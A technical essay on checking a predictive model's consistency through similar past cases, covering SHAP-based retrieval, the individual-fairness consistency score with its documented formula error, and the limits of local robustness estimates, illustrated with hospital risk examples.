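| Locally weighted | Feature values | Absolute SHAP value for the query case |

The system retrieves the nearest past cases and plots them around the query case, so that distance on the screen roughly matches dissimilarity. Each point's colour shows its true class, such as fraud or no fraud. If most of the nearest points are false alarms, the analyst has reason to doubt the new alert. Because the colours show true classes rather than the model's predictions, the plot gives evidence about whether the model is accurate but not about whether it treats similar cases consistently.

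The main experiment used simulated analysts. Weerts and colleagues split each dataset into training, test and "production" parts, trained a random forest on the first, and put the training and test cases in the reference set. The forest then raised alerts on the production data. For each alert, the simulated analyst's confidence was the share of neighbours that were truly positive, with closer neighbours counting for more:

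$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\sum_j y_j/d_j}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if that neighbour was truly positive and 0 if not. The researchers ranked the alerts once by this confidence and once by the forest's score, then compared the two rankings using mean average precision, which is higher when true positives come near the top. They repeated this with different numbers of neighbours, from 1 to 500.

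The simulated analyst mostly beat the forest on three of the four datasets (customers leaving a company, speech sounds, and the bank's fraud data). On the fourth, census data about income, the analyst did worse on average and beat the forest only for a narrow range of neighbour counts. SHAP distance worked best on every dataset except the customer data, where plain feature values and local weights retrieved better cases. An analyst who ignored the distances and only counted neighbours did worst on all four.

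The simulated analyst is in effect a second classifier, a nearest-neighbour method that often takes SHAP values as its input. The experiment shows that this classifier can rank alerts better than the forest. A human analyst would match its performance only by interpreting the plot according to the same formula.

On the speech and fraud data, beating the forest typically took about 20 neighbours or more. Weerts and colleagues conclude that a single retrieved case, as in Nugent and Cunningham's system, may be too little evidence. The figure of 20 applies to outcomes, which are partly chance. If five patients each have an 8% risk of death, all five survive about two times in three. A model normally gives the same output for the same case, so a consistency check can be informative with fewer neighbours.

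Four fraud analysts then tried the system individually while thinking aloud. Their screen showed the model's confidence, a chart of SHAP values and the plot of neighbours. On seven-point scales, they rated the system an average of 5.64 for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use. Their comments suggested that the plot matched their existing intuitions about which fraud rules to trust. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the test collected opinions from only four people and didn't measure whether they judged alerts more accurately, and one of the researchers worked for the bank.

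### Twin systems

The twin systems described earlier pair a neural network with a case library. The system searches the library for similar cases using feature weights taken from the network (Keane and Kenny, 2019, *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*).

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, search for cases with similar feature contributions instead of similar feature values. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. If each year of age adds half a point of risk, age contributes 35.5 points for a 71-year-old. For a neural network, an attribution method has to estimate the contributions. Kenny and Keane compared seven weighting methods by how closely the case library's predictions matched the network's, and weighting by contributions gave the closest match.

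The search uses contributions to the class the network predicted. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) point out in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that this finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons. *NObSP* (2026) takes a similar approach, but measures the angle between two lists of contributions. It therefore treats two cases as a perfect match if their contributions are in the same proportions, even when one set is ten times as large.

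### When agreement is built in

Retrieval of this kind weakens a consistency check, because it selects neighbours partly by the model's output on them. For SHAP it is possible to work out how much. One of the defining properties of SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call local accuracy, is that the values for a case add up to the model's output minus a baseline. If $\phi_0$ is the baseline and $\phi_j(x)$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for case $x$, then

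$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_j(x)$$

Subtracting the equation for a neighbour $c$ from the one for the query case $q$ removes the baseline. The difference between the outputs is then the sum of the differences between the SHAP values, and a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits its size:

$$|f(q)-f(c)|=\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\phi_j(q)-\phi_j(c)\big)\Big|\le\sqrt{m}\;\lVert\phi(q)-\phi(c)\rVert$$

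The model's outputs for two cases can differ by at most the SHAP distance times the square root of the number of features. With 16 features and a SHAP distance of one percentage point, the largest possible gap is four points, which occurs only if all 16 differences in SHAP values have the same size and sign. When the differences partly cancel, the gap is smaller, often about the size of the distance.

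Searching on SHAP values can hide the problem the check is meant to find. In the earlier example, the model gave a woman with pneumonia a 55% risk when the five patients most like her scored between 6% and 10%. Their scores differ from hers by at least 45 points, so with 16 features each of them must be at least 45/4, or about 11 points, away from her in SHAP distance. A search on SHAP values would probably pass over them and return other patients who score about 55%, and her doctor would conclude that the model was consistent. The linear model that adds 40 points for ward 6 would also pass the check, because the SHAP value for ward alone puts every patient from another ward at least 40 points away from her.

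The bound requires both cases to have the same baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes the usual choices, the model's average output or its output for a reference input. If the software draws a new background sample for each patient, the baselines differ slightly, and that difference adds to the possible gap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that SHAP values also depend on the rule for filling in absent features. Changing the rule may change which cases are neighbours, but the bound still holds if both cases use the same rule.

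The bound limits the gap between predictions in whatever units the explanation uses. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), for example, explains an income model's output in log odds. A gap of 0.4 in log odds is about ten percentage points when the predicted probability is near 50%, but only about one point when it is near 2%.

Lundberg and colleagues treat the built-in agreement between SHAP neighbours' outputs as a virtue. They grouped 2,000 people from a census by SHAP values, reasoning that if the attributions represent the model well, people in the same group will have similar outputs. They then judged attribution methods by how much of the variation in outputs the groups explained. That is a reasonable test of an attribution method, but because good attributions group people with similar outputs, similar outputs among SHAP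 neighbours are poor evidence that the model is consistent.

Other searches that use the model have the same weakness. Many neural networks turn each case into a list of internal numbers and compute the output from that list in a final linear step. For such networks, Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) prove a similar bound in the *Supplementary Material* to a paper on explaining models with examples. When they approximate a case by a mixture of other cases, the error in the output is at most a constant times the error in the internal numbers. The same reasoning applies to a single neighbour, so it also applies to the survey of clinicians described earlier, which retrieved patients by a model's internal numbers.

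For random forests, *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (2024) describes a similarity measure based on how often two cases end up in the same final branch. Each tree gives the same prediction to every case in a final branch, so if two patients share one in 90% of the trees, their risk scores can differ by at most ten percentage points.

Researchers often favour similarity measures that match a query with training cases from the class the model predicted for it, a property that a consistency check should avoid. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, require the most similar training case to belong to that class. Ordinary distance between inputs met this requirement 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 88.0% for distance in the network's last hidden layer and 99.6% for a measure based on the model's gradients.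 They recommend the gradient-based measure, partly because, like Poché and colleagues, they worry that a mismatch might lead users to question a valid prediction. The low figure for raw inputs doesn't prove that the models were inconsistent, since distance between inputs can be a poor measure of similarity, especially for images.

Hanawa and colleagues also reject any measure that ranks cases in nearly the same order when an untrained model replaces the trained one. For a consistency check, an unchanged order is an advantage, because the model's errors cannot affect a choice of neighbours that doesn't depend on the model.

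Weerts and colleagues' two weighted distances have a milder form of this problem. They use the model to decide which features matter but still compare feature values, so a sudden jump in the output between two similar patients can show up. Weights chosen by an expert avoid the problem because they don't depend on the model.

Retrieval through the model is still sound for other purposes. Weerts and colleagues used it to check how often the model had been right about cases it scored for similar reasons. The answer depends on outcomes, so SHAP distance doesn't determine it in advance. Held-out cases would be safer here too, since a forest's SHAP values for a training case add up to a partly memorised output. Retrieval through the model can also help diagnose a known error. Keane and Kenny show a network that misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the retrieved training cases are zeros that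 look very much like sixes.

Retrieval through the model can also find pairs of very different people with similar scores, such as a 71-year-old with pneumonia and a healthy 30-year-old. An ordinary similar-case search misses these pairs.

### Which cases to show

The nearest case is the obvious one to display, but a more distant case is sometimes more persuasive or informative. Suppose a hospital calls a patient high-risk if the model's output is 15% or more.

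| Case | Age | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query case | 71 | 24 | 91% | 8% | low |
| Nearest case | 70 | 24 | 91% | 7% | low |
| Case nearer the boundary | 76 | 28 | 89% | 13% | low |
| Nearest case with the opposite output | 78 | 30 | 88% | 17% | high |

The third patient is sicker than the query patient but still counts as low-risk, which makes the query patient's low-risk classification more convincing. *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* calls this an a fortiori argument and applies it in a system for bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children. Cummins and Bridge cite a 2004 experiment, on which Bridge also worked, in which an expert preferred this kind of case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

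The system in that experiment needed an expert to specify, for every feature and class, which differences made a case more convincing. Cummins and Bridge developed a simpler method. Its most basic version finds the case nearest to the query in the opposite class, then picks the case in the query's own class that is most similar to that opposite-class case. They tested this on records of 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, classified as over or under the legal alcohol limit. When 30 staff and students each compared an explanation from this version with one from the earlier system, 27 preferred the new one and two preferred the old.

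Every prediction in that test was correct, so it measured how well the cases persuaded people to accept correct predictions, but not whether boundary cases help people notice wrong ones. Cummins and Bridge also warn that cases near the boundary are more likely to contain errors in their recorded values or classes.

A boundary case from the same class cannot reveal a disagreement about the class, but it can help check the model if a doctor decides which patient is sicker without seeing the outputs. If the model gives a higher risk to the patient who is younger, breathes more slowly and has more oxygen in her blood, and the two patients match on everything else that matters, the doctor should ask why.

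The nearest case with the opposite output, which Keane and colleagues call the nearest unlike neighbour, tests the model more directly. In the table, the high-risk patient is seven years older and visibly sicker, so the change of class looks reasonable. If the nearest high-risk patient were a 72-year-old with the same breathing rate and oxygen, and an output of 31%, the doctor would have found an inconsistency worth investigating. When the output is a score, the search can look for the nearest case that differs by some minimum amount, such as ten points, to avoid flagging two patients who score 14% and 16%.

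Searching for disagreement has the opposite bias to searching through the model's explanations. A large reference set almost always contains a patient with the opposite output, even when the model works well. The display should therefore show how far that patient is from the query case and how many closer patients had the same output as the query case.

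## Scoring how far the model's outputs agree

A user with one query case and five neighbours can read the six outputs side by side. A hospital that wants to check thousands of predictions, or to know whether one disagreement is unusual, needs a score for how far the outputs agree. Most available scores come from research on individual fairness, the idea that a model should treat similar people alike.

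### A rule for every pair

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a Lipschitz condition. The outputs for two people may differ by no more than a constant times the distance between them. If $f$ is the model, $d$ the distance and $c$ the constant, every pair of cases must satisfy

$$|f(x_i)-f(x_j)|\le c\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

If $c$ is 0.1, two patients at a distance of 0.5 can differ by at most five percentage points in predicted risk, and two identical patients must get the same score. Dwork and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a distance measure suited to the task.

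The condition applies to the probability of each decision rather than to the decision itself. A model that outputs only yes or no has to switch somewhere, and the outputs for two people on either side of the switch differ by 1 however similar the people are, so no constant is large enough for every such pair. A probability can change gradually, which is also why scores work better than classes for a consistency check, when the model provides them.

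A single bad pair breaks the condition, and 10,000 patients form almost 50 million pairs. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) divide each pair's gap in output by the distance between the two records. They take the 99th percentile of these ratios because the maximum is less stable. Two almost identical records can produce a huge ratio from a trivial gap (0.02 at a distance of 0.001 gives 20). They count a model as fair if the 99th percentile is at most 1, but how strict that limit is depends on the units of distance. When outputs run from 0 to 1, any two people more than one unit apart pass automatically.

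A useless model can also satisfy the condition. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded have good reason to complain. Likewise, adding 20 points to every patient's risk leaves the gaps between patients unchanged.

### The consistency score

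Only close pairs put much pressure on a model. When two cases nearly coincide, the right-hand side of the condition is close to zero and the outputs have to be almost equal. So an analyst can keep just the $k$ nearest neighbours of each case, ignore the small distances to them, and measure how far the case's output is from theirs. The consistency score, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Fair Representations*, does this for all $n$ cases in a dataset:

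$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|f(x_i)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}f(x_j)\Big|$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of case $i$. The quantity between the bars is the local residual, the case's output minus its neighbours' average output. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1. A similar-case explanation requires the residual for one case, because the average over the dataset describes the whole model. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) also describes a simpler measure, based on Dwork and colleagues' rule, that counts the pairs of similar people who receive the same class.

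The formula first circulated with an error. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, mention in a footnote that they fixed "a minor bug" in Zemel and colleagues' version. An early edition of the documentation for AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness, has the factor $1/k$ in the wrong place:

$$1-\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|f(x_i)-\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}f(x_j)\Big|$$

This version subtracts the sum of the neighbours' outputs instead of their average. With five neighbours and all outputs equal to 1, the sum is 5 and the difference is 4. The score is then 1 − 4/5, or 0.2, whereas the corrected formula gives 1. If all outputs are 0, both versions give 1. The faulty version therefore rates a model that rejects everyone as perfectly consistent and one that accepts everyone as very inconsistent.

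The faulty formula can also hide a real disagreement. Suppose the query case and one neighbour have an output of 1 and the other four neighbours have 0. The neighbours' outputs add up to 1, so the faulty formula gives a perfect consistency score of 1, while the corrected one gives 0.2. A later edition of the AIF360 documentation has the corrected formula, with five neighbours as the default. Comparing published consistency scores therefore requires knowing which formula produced them.

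Lahoti and colleagues repaired the formula differently. They average the absolute gaps between a case's output and those of each of its ten neighbours. The two repairs can give very different results for scores, but they are equivalent for classes coded 0 or 1, because both then give the share of neighbours in the other class.

### One case, several answers

In this invented example, the model gives the query case a score of 0.62, and the hospital classes anyone above 0.5 as high-risk.

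| Neighbour | Output | Gap from query case | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.04 | yes |
| B | 0.55 | 0.07 | yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.32 | no |
| D | 0.66 | 0.04 | yes |
| E | 0.21 | 0.41 | no |

The neighbours' average output is 0.46, so the local residual is 0.16. The mean pairwise gap is 0.176. Subtracting the residual and the gap from 1 gives consistency scores of 0.84 and 0.824. Three of the five neighbours agree on the class, which gives a score of 0.6. The same five neighbours could therefore be reported as "84% consistent" or "60% consistent", depending on the measure.

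None of these figures shows the pattern in the table. Three neighbours score within seven points of the query case, and the other two score more than 30 points lower. Nobody scores near the average of 0.46. The user has to look at the individual outputs to see the two groups, and then find out what separates C and E from the rest.

The sign of the residual is also worth keeping. Here it is positive, so the model rates this patient as riskier than similar patients. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home would worry more about a residual of −0.16.

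The residual and the mean gap are close in this example because only D scores higher than the query case, and only slightly. When some neighbours score higher than the query case and others score lower, their differences cancel in the average. Zhao and Ng (2026) show this effect with small made-up cases in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, including the last two rows below.

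| Query case | Neighbours | Local residual | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.58, 0.55, 0.30, 0.66, 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.2, 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | −0.167 | 0.167 | 0.5 |

In the second row, every neighbour's score is 40 points from the query case's, yet the residual is zero. A user who saw only the residual would conclude that the model was perfectly consistent in a region where its scores range from 10% to 90%. The mean gap of 40 points shows the disagreement. In the last row, the mean gap equals the size of the residual, and only the largest gap shows that one neighbour scored 1.0. Reporting all three measures for a single patient takes no extra effort.

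### Counting the cases that pass

Averaging over a whole dataset hides more. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025), in *Beyond consistency*, were concerned, as Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report, that the average could obscure how individuals fare and that the score depends heavily on the chosen distance. They work with classes, so a case's consistency is the share of its neighbours in the same class. They then set a threshold, such as 0.5, and summarise the dataset in two ways, which Zhao and Ng set out:

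- The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of cases whose consistency reaches the threshold.
- Balanced Conditioned Consistency is the average consistency over all cases, with any case below the threshold counted as zero.

Suppose two models each have an average consistency of 0.8 with five neighbours. In the first, every patient gets the same class as four of the five, while in the second, three quarters of patients get the same class as all five and a quarter get the same class as only one. At a threshold of 0.5, the first model scores 1 on the proportional measure and the second 0.75, compared with 0.8 and 0.75 on the balanced measure. The difference is obvious from the proportional scores because a quarter of the second model's patients got a class that most of their neighbours didn't.

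Zhao and Ng computed these measures for neural networks trained on two standard datasets. One network predicted which people in a census earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. With five neighbours, average consistency was 0.89 on the census data and 0.88 on the reoffending data, and about 9% and 10% of people, respectively, fell below the threshold. With 15 neighbours, the averages dropped to 0.87 and 0.83. A larger $k$ brings in more distant people, for whom different outputs are easier to justify, so scores with different values of $k$ aren't comparable.

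Waller and colleagues also built a dashboard for exploring such measures. The *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package* takes a table of people with their yes-or-no classifications. Users decide how to group each attribute's values and how far apart two values are, and the dashboard computes five consistency measures. They can then compare one person's attributes and classification with those of the most similar people. Letting users set the similarity rule is sensible, since a doctor can check whether a disagreement remains under a different definition of a close match. But the dashboard uses only the classifications, so it can't distinguish a score of 51% from one of 99%.

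### Weighting neighbours by similarity

A plain average gives the fifth-nearest neighbour as much say as the nearest. Zhao and Ng use a weighted average instead. Their local residual is

$$r_i=f(x_i)-\sum_j P_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}}{\sum_l W_{il}},\qquad W_{ij}=e^{-\gamma d_{ij}^2}$$

for cases within a radius $\tau$, and more distant cases get no weight. Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two cases. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

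The weights can change the result considerably. In the five-neighbour example, suppose C and E, the two low scorers, are the farthest away and count a quarter as much as the others. The weighted average rises to 0.55 and the residual shrinks to 0.07. If C and E are instead the closest, and the other three count a quarter as much, the residual grows to 0.27. The second situation is more troubling because the patients most like the query case have very different scores from it.

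In Zhao and Ng's main experiments, though, the weighting had almost no effect. They set $\gamma$ to 0.001 and the radius to 5, so a neighbour at the edge had a weight of $e^{-0.025}$, or 97.5% of the weight of an identical case. The radius was also large enough to take in between 5% and 10% of all pairs in the census data, so in a test set of about 9,300 people, a typical person had at least several hundred "neighbours". Their results therefore describe agreement with a broad group of roughly comparable people, which is a looser test than comparing a patient with five close matches.

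Zhao and Ng prove that the residual is never large if the model obeys the Lipschitz condition for every pair within the radius. The proof takes three steps. Because the weights add up to 1, the residual is a weighted average of the differences between the case and its neighbours. The size of an average is at most the average size. And each difference is at most $c$ times a distance that is itself at most $\tau$:

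$$|r_i|=\Big|\sum_j P_{ij}\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)\Big|\le\sum_j P_{ij}\,|f(x_i)-f(x_j)|\le c\,\tau$$

With $c$ at 0.1 and a radius of 2, the residual cannot exceed 0.2 if every neighbour meets the condition. A residual of 0.25 would therefore prove that at least one neighbour breaks it. A small residual does not prove that every neighbour meets the condition, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. If the four neighbours with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 all lie at a distance of 1 from the query case, each gap of 0.4 is four times what the condition allows, yet the residual is zero.

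### Cases with nobody to compare

Zhao and Ng include each case in its own average so that the formula still works when no other case lies within the radius. An isolated case's average is then its own output, so its residual is always zero, which they warn is not evidence of fairness. Including the case also shrinks the residual when there are few neighbours. For example, a patient who scores 0.62 and has one near-identical neighbour at 0.22 gets a residual of about 0.20, half the gap between their scores. A similar-case check on one patient should therefore leave that patient out of the average.

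In four of Zhao and Ng's seven datasets, fewer than 2% of people were isolated. The share was highest in a set of 481 heart-attack patients, where at least a quarter of the test cases had no neighbour within the radius. Isolated cases make a model look better than it is because they count as passes. If 30% of all patients have residuals above some tolerance and a quarter of patients are isolated, the failure rate among those who can be checked is 40%. Zhao and Ng report coverage separately for this reason.

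Isolation may also explain Zhao and Ng's most striking examples of disagreement between measures. Their residual and Waller and colleagues' class-based measure ranked individuals quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.26 on the census data and about zero on the reoffending data. Zhao and Ng attribute this to the difference between scores and classes. People on opposite sides of a cut-off can have nearly equal scores, and people on the same side can have very different ones.

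That doesn't fit one of the people they single out, whom the model scored at 0.04. This person's five nearest neighbours were all in the opposite class, so their scores differed from this person's by at least 0.46, assuming the usual cut-off of 0.5. Yet the residual was in the lowest 0.01% of the test set. About 1.5% of the test set was isolated and had a residual of exactly zero. This person was almost certainly in that group, which would mean that the class-based measure used five people outside the radius and the residual used nobody.

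### Training a model to agree

Zhao and Ng mainly wanted to train more consistent models. They added a penalty for large residuals to the usual training objective and increased the penalty in steps. The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty on the two classification datasets. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

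| Dataset | Penalty | Residual score | Mean gap between neighbours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | none | 0.075 | 0.262 | 0.877 |
| Census income | strongest | 0.014 | 0.197 | 0.874 |
| Reoffending | none | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.674 |
| Reoffending | strongest | 0.0002 | 0.089 | 0.618 |

On the census data, the residual score fell by 81%, but the mean gap fell by only 25%, and people whom the method treats as comparable still differed by almost 20 points on average. Because the radius is wide, some of that gap must reflect real differences between these people. Still, real models, not just made-up cases, can have a tiny residual and large gaps.

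The penalty's effect on accuracy varied by dataset. On salary data, a light penalty reduced the model's typical error from 5,252 to 5,097 and the mean gap by about a tenth. A conventional penalty on every pairwise gap, even at its lightest setting, cut the mean gap by more than half but doubled the error. On the heart-attack data, over five runs, the strongest penalty cut the average residual from 6.29 to 0.15 (in units of log risk), but the model's score for ranking patients by risk fell from 0.67 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. On data about released prisoners, the ranking score rose from 0.56 to 0.64.

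The heart-attack result is a less extreme case of the problem in Fleisher's example of a college that rejects everyone. The easiest way to give similar patients similar scores is to give all patients similar scores. A supplier that advertises a high consistency score should therefore report the model's accuracy beside it.

### When the neighbours change

A patient's residual depends on the reference set as well as the patient. If a hospital adds a winter's influenza admissions to its records, a patient may get new neighbours and a new residual, even though the model's output for her hasn't changed. Zhao and Ng recommend checking new cases one at a time against a fixed reference population.

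Small errors in the records can have the same effect. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, Maity (2026) holds the model's outputs fixed and asks how much a consistency score can change when the features shift slightly. If no record moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the distance between two records changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. The fifth-nearest neighbour may move away by $2\varepsilon$ while the sixth comes closer by the same amount, so the five nearest neighbours are certain to stay the same if the sixth starts more than $4\varepsilon$ farther away than the fifth. If only the query case's record may be wrong, a margin of $2\varepsilon$ is enough.

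Maity shows that if the set does change, an average over $k$ neighbours moves by at most $M/k$ for each case that enters or leaves, where $M$ is the largest possible value for a single pair. With five neighbours, one replacement can change the result a lot. Replacing E in the earlier example, who scores 0.21, with someone who scores 0.60 cuts the residual from 0.16 to 0.08 and the mean gap from 0.176 to 0.098. With 50 neighbours, one replacement has little effect, but the neighbours are less alike. A simple precaution is to look at the sixth and seventh cases too, and to recompute the residual if they are almost as close as the fifth.

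### Judging whether a residual is large

Whether a residual is large depends on the model. A difference of 0.16 may be routine for a model that spreads its scores widely but extraordinary for one that rarely goes above 0.2. Ranking the query case's residual against those of every case in the reference set shows how unusual it is, provided all the residuals are computed with the same distance, weights and number of neighbours. Zhao and Ng express individual residuals as percentiles of the test set in this way. If 40 of 1,000 past patients have residuals of at least 0.16 in either direction, a query case with a residual of 0.16 is in the top 4%.

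The ranking has to exclude isolated cases, because their residuals are automatically zero and make every other residual look larger by comparison. Training cases can have the opposite effect, because memorised outcomes inflate their residuals and can make a worrying residual of 0.16 look ordinary. Patients with rare conditions also tend to have larger residuals simply because their neighbours are farther away, so it is fairer to rank them against patients whose neighbours are about as distant.

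Differences in raw probability can understate disagreement when risks are low. If a patient scores 6% and her neighbours average 2%, the residual is only 0.04, even though the model scores her risk at three times the average for similar patients. That residual would rank well below the 0.16 for a patient who scores 62% and whose neighbours average 46%. Converting the scores to log odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) reverses the order, giving a difference of 1.14 for the first patient and 0.65 for the second.

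One of Zhao and Ng's variants also averages the neighbours' scores in log odds, which makes the average less sensitive to a single high score when most are low. If four neighbours score 1% and the fifth scores 30%, the ordinary average is 6.8% and the log-odds version is 2.1%.

A rank can't replace the size of the residual, since some patients will always be in the top 4%, even if the model is very consistent and their residuals are under a percentage point. A residual of 0.16 is still a concern if it ranks in the middle, because half the patients in the records then have scores that differ from those of similar patients by at least 16 percentage points. In that case, the hospital should question the model rather than one prediction.

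## What agreement does and does not show about robustness

A model is robust around a patient if no small change in her details would move her score much. When her neighbours all score about the same as she does, a doctor may take this as stronger evidence of robustness than it is.

Local robustness depends on a radius $\varepsilon$ and a tolerance $\delta$, which someone has to choose. The model $f$ is locally robust at the query case $q$ if

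$$|f(q)-f(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\text{ with }d(q,x)\le\varepsilon$$

The words "every $x$" cover patients whom no hospital has ever admitted. An analyst who has only the records can compute something weaker, the local Lipschitz estimate. This is the largest ratio of output gap to distance among the recorded neighbours $N(q)$:

$$\hat L(q)=\max_{c\in N(q)}\frac{|f(q)-f(c)|}{d(q,c)}$$

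The measure comes from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), which uses it to test whether explanations change abruptly between similar inputs. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) gives a version for a black box's predicted probabilities. In this invented example, the query case scores 8%.

| Neighbour | Distance | Output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 7% | 0.05 |
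| B | 0.4 | 11% | 0.075 |
| C | 0.5 | 6% | 0.04 |

The estimate is 0.075, which is within a limit of 0.1. If the hospital finds a fourth neighbour at a distance of 0.3 with an output of 26%, the estimate rises to 0.6. The estimate is a maximum, so another neighbour can raise it but never lower it. It is therefore only a lower bound on how sharply the output changes nearby.

### Why agreement proves so little

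Suppose two recorded patients are identical except for blood urea, which is 7.0 in one and 7.4 in the other (in millimoles per litre). The model gives both an 8% risk, so the estimate from this pair is zero. But between 7.15 and 7.25 the model's score climbs to 60% and drops back again:

$$f(u)=0.08+0.52\,\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{|u-7.2|}{0.05}\Big)$$

Near the peak, a change of a hundredth of a unit moves the score by about ten points. The model gives the next patient with a urea of 7.2 a 60% risk, and the two records contained no sign of this. More records may not help much. If 39 past patients match her on everything else, and each has a 1% chance of a urea value inside the spike, the chance that all 39 values fall outside it is about two in three.

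Spikes like this are plausible in models built from decision trees. A tree divides each feature into ranges, and one that fits its training data too closely can create a narrow range around the value of a single patient who died.

Agreement is still some evidence of robustness. If the neighbours are a random sample of the patients within the radius, each one that agrees makes it less likely that disagreement is common there. But five is a small sample. Even if 45% of such patients would get a clearly different score, all five neighbours would agree about one time in twenty. Ruling out a disagreement rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 agreeing neighbours.

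Disagreement is much stronger evidence than agreement. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that individual fairness differs from other kinds because a small set of people should be enough to prove a violation. The proof should hold in any population that includes those people, as long as their treatment is unchanged. Their example is a rejected university applicant who can point to a friend from the same school who was accepted with lower grades. Two people are always enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition.

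A bad pair remains however many patients a hospital adds. A patient's local residual depends on an average, so the hospital can reduce it to zero by adding neighbours whose scores offset the difference. Ben-David and colleagues make the same point about comparisons between groups, where adding or removing one person can turn an unfair result into a fair one.

Agreement across a finite set of patients cannot prove that the model is fair to everyone. A hospital can check every pair in its own records, but this only shows whether the model is fair to those patients, not to future ones.

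### Recorded patients, constructed patients and proofs

An analyst can fill the gaps between recorded patients with synthetic patients. For example, they can copy the query case, vary the urea from 7.0 to 7.4 in steps of 0.02, and run the model on each of the 21 copies. Five of those copies would fall inside the spike. This works well for one feature at a time, but trying 21 values for each of ten features in every combination would take about 17 trillion runs.

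Constructed patients may also be impossible. If an analyst changes systolic and diastolic blood pressure independently, some copies will have a diastolic pressure above the systolic. An unreasonable score for such a record does no harm unless a typing error produces that record. Ben-David and colleagues discuss this trade-off when judging fairness. Counting "hypothetical" individuals as evidence may be too strict, because they may never occur. But if the model treats someone fairly compared with every hypothetical person, that guarantee holds in any population.

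A proof can cover every point in a region without trying them one by one. It needs an upper bound on how fast the output can change, which an analyst normally works out from the model's internals. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) separates such provable bounds from heuristic estimates, which may turn out too low. Suppose an analyst proves that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the query case scores 8% and the cut-off for high risk is 15%, no patient closer than

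$$\frac{0.15-0.08}{L}$$

can be high-risk. With $L$ at 0.1, that radius is 0.7. If the best provable bound is 1, the radius shrinks to 0.07, which may be smaller than the difference between two readings from the same patient. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of neural networks designed to have a known bound, accordingly lists two requirements, a way to build such networks and a way to make their guarantees large enough to be useful.

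| Method | Cases examined | What a large gap shows | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded neighbours | Real patients, often few | The model scores two similar real patients very differently | The model is consistent on these patients |
| Constructed neighbours | Altered copies, as many as the analyst can run | The score changes sharply, perhaps only for impossible patients | The model is consistent at the points tried |
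| Formal verification | Every point in a region | The same as for constructed neighbours, if the method produces an example | No point in the region exceeds the limit |

A failed attempt at verification may show nothing, because the bound may simply be too loose.

CLEVER, a method that falls between sampling and proof, measures how steeply a network's output changes at many sampled points and uses statistics to estimate the steepest change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports the objection that this is only a statistical approximation, so the true limit may be worse. CLEVER also needs the network's gradients, which a hospital with a black-box model doesn't have. An outsider can do better with some knowledge of the model's form. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a restricted setting in which a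 limited number of queries is enough to determine whether a given input is vulnerable. Without such knowledge, the model's output could change sharply anywhere the outsider hasn't tested.

### A robust model can be wrong

Even a proof of robustness does not show that a model's predictions are correct. If 8% of pneumonia patients die, a model that gives every patient an 8% risk has a perfect consistency score and a local Lipschitz estimate of zero, and it is provably robust at any radius. Its predictions are right on average, but they are useless to a doctor because they don't distinguish patients who are dying from those who could go home.

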